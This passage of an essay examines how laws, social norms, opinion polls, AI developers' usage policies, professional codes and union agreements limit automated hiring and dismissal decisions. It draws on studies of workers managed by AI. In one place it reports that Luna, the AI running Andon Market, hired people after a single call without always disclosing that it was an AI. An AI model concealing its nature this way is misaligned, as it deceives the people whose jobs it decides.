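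Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints without written consent, even if they have suffered no other harm. White Castle, a fast-food chain, had employees scan their fingerprints to see their payslips. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan could be a separate violation, and the company estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award of damages.

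This is a good argument against damages that multiply regardless of harm, but a weaker one against letting workers sue at all. A law could reserve lawsuits for workers who have lost a job or pay, give employers 30 days to correct a faulty notice, and limit awards to lost wages and reasonable legal costs. The café chain would then pay nothing for its badly placed notice, while the warehouse worker could recover wages lost because nobody checked the scanner.

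Legislators cannot easily exempt harmless tools by name. A café's scheduling program is harmless when it fills a rota, but much less so when someone loses their job because of its count of missed shifts. A rule based on the consequences for workers handles this better than a list of approved software.

Some employers would still pay to settle weak claims, and small firms would find this hardest. Legislators could reasonably accept that objection if officials reliably found and punished token reviews. It is much less persuasive where enforcement resembles New York's under Local Law 144. The agency enforcing that law received two complaints in two years, and another agency's auditors found most of the problems.

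## What social norms do without legal force

Even where legal enforcement is weak, employers are not entirely free, because colleagues, customers and job seekers can punish conduct that no official notices. The IBM page was never law, so outside the company it could only ever have worked as a social norm, if it constrains anyone today at all.

### How norms work

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a social norm provided that they expect most others in their group to follow it and believe those others think they should too. Some also expect to be punished if they don't.

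A warehouse supervisor who always talks to workers before approving their dismissal may be following a personal moral rule or a social norm. It is a moral rule if she would do this whatever anyone else did, and a norm if she would stop on learning that supervisors at the company's other sites don't. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the norm breaks down more easily.

Writing a rule down therefore does not make it a norm. People who share the photograph of the IBM page show one another that they accept its rule, which may strengthen the norm among them. But how dismissals are decided depends on what managers expect of one another, and many managers have probably never seen the page.

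The best-known study of norms working without law is Robert Ellickson's *Order without Law* (1991), about cattle in Shasta County, California. In some parts of the county, the law made owners pay for damage by stray cattle even if they had not been careless. In others, owners usually owed nothing if the damaged land had no fence. Ellickson found that neighbours mostly ignored this difference and thought owners everywhere should control their animals and answer for them. A good owner fetched the stray animals and apologised, and the neighbour tolerated minor damage, expecting similar patience in return. If an owner kept letting cattle stray, neighbours gossiped and then threatened to harm the animals, but they hardly ever sued.

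This norm was stricter than the law in much of the county. It resembles the weaker premise behind the IBM rule, that someone must answer for what a machine does. But Ellickson attributed its success to a close-knit community, where people dealt with each other repeatedly, knew who had done what, and could all retaliate. A small shop meets some of these conditions, but a platform that rejects thousands of applicants meets none.

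| | Social norm | Legal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Shared expectations in a group | A legislature, regulator or court |
| Precision | Vague at the edges | Definitions, thresholds and exceptions |
| Sanction | Disapproval, gossip, loss of staff or customers | Fines, damages, court orders |
| Appeal | None, apart from arguing with the critics | A higher authority or court |

Because social norms are vague, they can be harder to evade than a law. An employer can escape New York's audit law by giving a software score and an interview equal weight, but this would not satisfy a critic who thinks a machine is rejecting people. The lack of an appeal is a serious drawback, because critics may punish an employer because of a headline, and headlines about Andon Market attributed the dismissal to the machine alone.

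### What people say about AI bosses

Opinion polls show widespread support for something like the IBM rule. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final hiring decision without human supervision, and about a third would let it assist. For each of the high-stakes decisions in the survey, which also included loans and parole, between 45% and 54% would not use AI at all. Refusing any use of AI is stricter than the IBM page, which does not forbid a computer to advise. The survey also found that 76% want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, while fewer than 6% disagree.

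YouGov asked Americans in June 2026 what they would let AI do at work. The table shows the percentage of workers who definitely would not allow each use. For three of the uses, it also shows how many workers who use AI at least daily, and how many who never use it, definitely or probably would allow it.

| What AI would do | All workers: definitely not | Daily users: willing | Never use AI: willing |
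|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether they or a coworker is laid off | 61 | – | – |
| Decide on their raise or promotion | 49 | – | – |
| Monitor productivity and report to their manager | 43 | 55 | 18 |
| Evaluate their performance | 42 | 59 | 8 |
| Assign daily tasks and set their schedule | 31 | 69 | 14 |

Opposition is stronger when a decision has more serious consequences for the worker. Adoption was also lower for such decisions in the OECD's survey of employers outside the United States. The gap in opposition between daily users of AI and people who never use it could mean that familiarity weakens the norm or that people who dislike AI avoid it. One poll cannot separate these explanations.

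Opposition to AI management varies greatly with the wording of the question. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 80% of Americans said they would not take a job where their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned tasks and schedules. Human Resources Director's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* reports that the result was similar across incomes and job types, and that 82% of Generation Z were unwilling. Yet in YouGov's poll, only 31% of workers definitely ruled out letting AI assign tasks and schedules. Part of the difference arises because YouGov's figure leaves out people who probably would not allow it. But people may also object more to having a machine as their boss than to having it do a boss's work. If so, an employer can avoid much of the disapproval by calling the same software a scheduling tool.

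These polls measure attitudes, which are only part of a norm in Bicchieri's sense. They don't cover what respondents think others do or approve of, or whether respondents would give up a job or a purchase over the issue. A better test would be to ask personnel managers how many of their peers let software decide dismissals and how many would object to it, and to pay them for accurate guesses. Software may already assign work to many of the 80%, since most American managers in the OECD survey reported tools of that kind.

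The dismissal at Andon Market brought public disapproval. KQED reports that some advocates warned of an age of "robo-bosses". Barmann called the shop a stunt, but also a possible sign of what ordinary businesses will do. Even Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs worried that developers are training models to be more "ruthless" and that people may not want to live with the result. But Andon Labs studies AI managers and benefits from attention, so the criticism may have done it little harm, while a supermarket chain would have more to lose from the same headlines.

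Andon Labs had people review and carry out the dismissal, although SB 947 was not yet law. This is modest evidence that the norm influences even a company whose business is testing its limits.

### How people behave under AI managers

Workers who disapprove of AI managers may not act on their disapproval. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, describes an "attitude-behavior gap" in *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024): workers behaved alike under human and AI managers, although a survey found strong disapproval of AI managers.

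In one experiment, researchers hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to complete a 100-question personality test. They told each person that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. A day later, 363 returned for the result. The researchers deliberately gave about half of them the wrong result, so some conscientious workers were told they would not get the bonus.

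Whether the manager was an algorithm or a researcher made no detectable difference. Under the algorithm, 63.9% of workers took the test seriously, compared with 64.3% under the researcher. Motivation and willingness to do a similar task again did not differ significantly either. Conscientious workers who lost the bonus thought this was unfair, but no more so when the algorithm had decided than when the researcher had.

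The disapproval came from a separate survey of 488 people in Britain, 66% of whom opposed replacing human managers with AI, so the study does not show that anyone acted against their stated views. The experiment also gave workers little reason to react. The "human manager" was a stranger they never met, who applied the same criteria as the algorithm, and they stood to lose only $1.30, with no job at risk. The result still suggests that people will not necessarily work less or leave just because a machine evaluates them.

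In the British survey, people who thought that AI managers would leave them no channel to appeal were much less likely to accept them (a correlation of −0.43). Belief in the machine's competence was more weakly correlated with acceptance (0.15). Many people's objection therefore seems to be partly about accountability, and better software alone may not remove it.

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether AI management weakens the reactions that normally restrain employers. In the experiment, 382 workers crafted an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. After each of three rounds, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced and paid them 0, 20 or 50 cents. Human managers paid 29 cents a round on average. An AI manager that followed fixed rules paid 18 cents, about 40%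 less, without a detectable drop in motivation or perceived fairness.

The title overstates this a little, because the workers under the AI never saw what human managers paid. Human managers rated 46% of workers as advanced, though only 31% had described themselves that way. The AI rated 88% as intermediate, which was also the most common self-assessment, so many of its workers may not have been disappointed at all. Under the AI, workers' sense of fairness also depended less on whether the rating matched their self-assessment, which is better evidence that people react less strongly to a machine. A harsher AI that paid only 11 cents still reduced both motivation and perceived fairness.

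When a human manager gave the rating after seeing the AI's recommendation, workers again judged its fairness by comparing it with their own assessment. A person who delivers a machine's decision may therefore restore some of the social pressure on the employer, because workers have someone to be angry with. But that pressure restrains the company only if the person has enough influence to pass it on instead of just absorbing it.

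The participants were mostly young men who worked for about 40 minutes and could not talk to each other. Real colleagues compare their pay and complain together, and some also complain publicly. *Employees Absolutely Loath AI in the Workplace, Survey Finds* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a rapid rise in hostility to AI in employees' reviews of their employers. The reviews concern workplace AI in general, but they show how a norm can affect recruitment.

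### Rules between norm and law

Some rules are not statutes but have more force than social disapproval. AI developers, for example, set conditions on how customers may use their models. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 requires human review of high-stakes employment decisions. Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect in September 2025, treats CV screening and other employment decisions as high-risk. It requires a qualified professional to review the output before the decision is final, and the customer to disclose its use of AI. But Anthropic has said that these requirements apply to consumer products, not to dealings between businesses. Software that an employer uses on its own staff does not clearly fit either description.

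A developer can cut off a customer that breaks its rules, which would hurt a company that has built its personnel system around the model. Both developers publish reports about accounts they have banned, but these mostly concern hacking, fraud and propaganda. No employer is publicly known to have lost access for automating dismissals. Violations are hard to detect because the developer may see a model recommend a dismissal but not whether a manager then examined the file. If the employer runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer cannot see how the model is used.

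Andon Market's hiring shows how uncertain these policies are. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's models, offered some people jobs after one phone call and did not always disclose that it was an AI. If the requirements for employment decisions applied, the shop probably did not meet them. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs on earlier experiments in which AI ran a shop, and has not publicly objected to this one.

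Companies also write policies for themselves. IBM now states in its principles that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, which is much less definite than the 1979 page. A manager could cite these principles to support software that advises people, and perhaps software that makes decisions while people do other work. A specific internal policy can be powerful because a manager who breaks it may lose their job, but the company can withdraw the policy whenever it becomes inconvenient.

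Professional codes give personnel managers a standard from outside the company. SHRM asks its members, in its code of ethics, to promote fairness and treat people with dignity. In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development can discipline or expel members who break its code. Neither body can stop anyone from working as a personnel manager, since the job requires no licence. A code mainly helps managers who already want to refuse to carry out an unexplained dismissal, because they can present the refusal as a professional duty instead of a personal opinion.

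In Britain, Acas, a public body that helps resolve workplace disputes, also publishes a code on discipline that comes closer to law. Under the code, an employer should investigate, meet the employee and offer an appeal. Breaking it is not in itself unlawful, but an employment tribunal can raise compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored it. In the warehouse, the meeting would have let the worker mention the scanner's battery.

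Collective agreements go further, because they are often enforceable contracts. The Teamsters union's national agreement with the delivery company UPS bars dismissals based solely on GPS data, except for dishonesty. For other offences, UPS must confirm the violation by direct observation or other corroborating evidence. The supervisor who read the same scanner log twice would not have met this standard. California's SB 947 uses similar wording but lets the reviewer rely on the system's own data, so a union could protect its members better by waiving the act in exchange for a clause like the Teamsters'.

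The 2021 agreement for Spanish banks gives employees a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows them, and lets employees who disagree ask for a person to intervene. The agreement covers the whole industry, so a bank that follows it does not have to worry that competitors are saving money by ignoring it.

### Whether norms survive competition

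A common objection to relying on norms is that if one warehouse company gives workers a hearing before dismissing them and its competitors don't, it will have higher costs and sooner or later stop holding the hearings.

A simple model shows when this happens. Let *s* be what a company saves by breaking the norm, *d* the cost of disapproval if every competitor still follows it, and *q* the share of competitors that do. If disapproval fades in proportion as the practice spreads, breaking the norm pays when

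*s* > *q* × *d*.

The company that skipped 1,000 reviews saved $196,000. If it would lose $300,000 in reputation and staff by being the only one to skip them, and proportionally less as competitors did the same, skipping pays once fewer than about 65% of its competitors follow the norm. Until then the norm looks secure. If slightly more than a third abandon it, perhaps because they are in financial trouble, the rest immediately have a reason to abandon it too.

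Bicchieri and Erte Xiao found a similar effect in *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009). Participants divided money with a stranger after learning what earlier participants had done or had thought right. When the two conflicted, what others had done influenced them more. Polls showing that the public disapproves of automated dismissal may therefore not restrain a manager who believes that competitors already use it. Campaigners can even do damage by exaggerating how common it is. The ResumeBuilder survey that California's unions cited, for example, could reassure such a manager.

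Competition does not always push employers to ignore the norm, though. For a company that needs skilled workers, a reputation for hearing them may save more than it costs. The norm is weakest where *d* is small from the start, as with rejected applicants who never learn that software scored them. Employers can ignore it in such cases even without pressure from competitors.

### Refusing to act on a machine's word

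Social norms may reach decisions the law cannot, because managers and staff may refuse to carry out a machine's instructions. A supervisor who ignores a bad recommendation to dismiss a worker saves that worker's job, even if no court ever learns of it. Some Amazon warehouse managers have ignored recommendations from staffing software. *No AI takeover* (2026), in Human Resources Director, describes a survey by the CV-writing company Resume Now in which workers seemed to treat AI as a source of information, not an authority, and to keep responsibility for their decisions.

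A machine may still influence people who describe themselves this way, as it did participants in the University of Washington experiment who disliked its advice. Workplaces can also develop the opposite norm. In the team that Lee and colleagues describe, recruiters had to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with the AI. A new recruiter there would learn that following the software is normal and that overruling it is a little suspect.

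Refusal also requires that a person be involved in carrying out the decision. If software recommends a dismissal and a manager has to tell the worker, the manager can object. If the software closes the worker's account and sends the notice itself, no employee has to do anything. An employer that expects resistance can therefore automate the last step too. A legal duty to involve a person is useful even if the law cannot ensure a careful review, because it keeps someone in a position to object. Whether that person does so depends partly on norms and on protection from retaliation.

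### From norm to law and back

People often turn to law when a norm stops working on someone. When one large rancher in Shasta County repeatedly let his cattle stray and seemed indifferent to gossip, some of his neighbours petitioned the county to change the legal rule for the area. Employers that follow a norm can also want it made law, since a law stops competitors from undercutting them by ignoring the norm.

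SB 947 also began with a widely shared view. Rutgers reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation of AI. But legislators had to turn the belief that people should decide into duties that officials could enforce. Employers had a say in the wording, and the result was a duty to corroborate some decisions.

A weak law can displace a stronger norm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped it. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

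SB 947's $500 penalty could have a similar effect, but a more likely danger is that employers will treat the act's minimum as their whole duty. Suppose a warehouse has always expected supervisors to talk to workers before dismissing them. When the act takes effect, the company's lawyers replace that custom with a form on which supervisors confirm that a human has corroborated the automated system's output. A supervisor who checks the scanner log and ticks the box has done everything the form requires. If colleagues complain that nobody spoke to the worker, the company can answer that it followed the law, whereas before the act it would have had to defend the dismissal.

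A law can also strengthen a norm by showing managers that society takes the matter seriously and by giving reluctant supervisors something to cite. The evidence from ten day-care centres is too limited to predict whether a law would strengthen or weaken the norm in California. Legislators can reduce the risk of weakening it by requiring what a conscientious manager would do anyway, such as hearing the worker before the dismissal, so that an employer who does the legal minimum still follows the norm.
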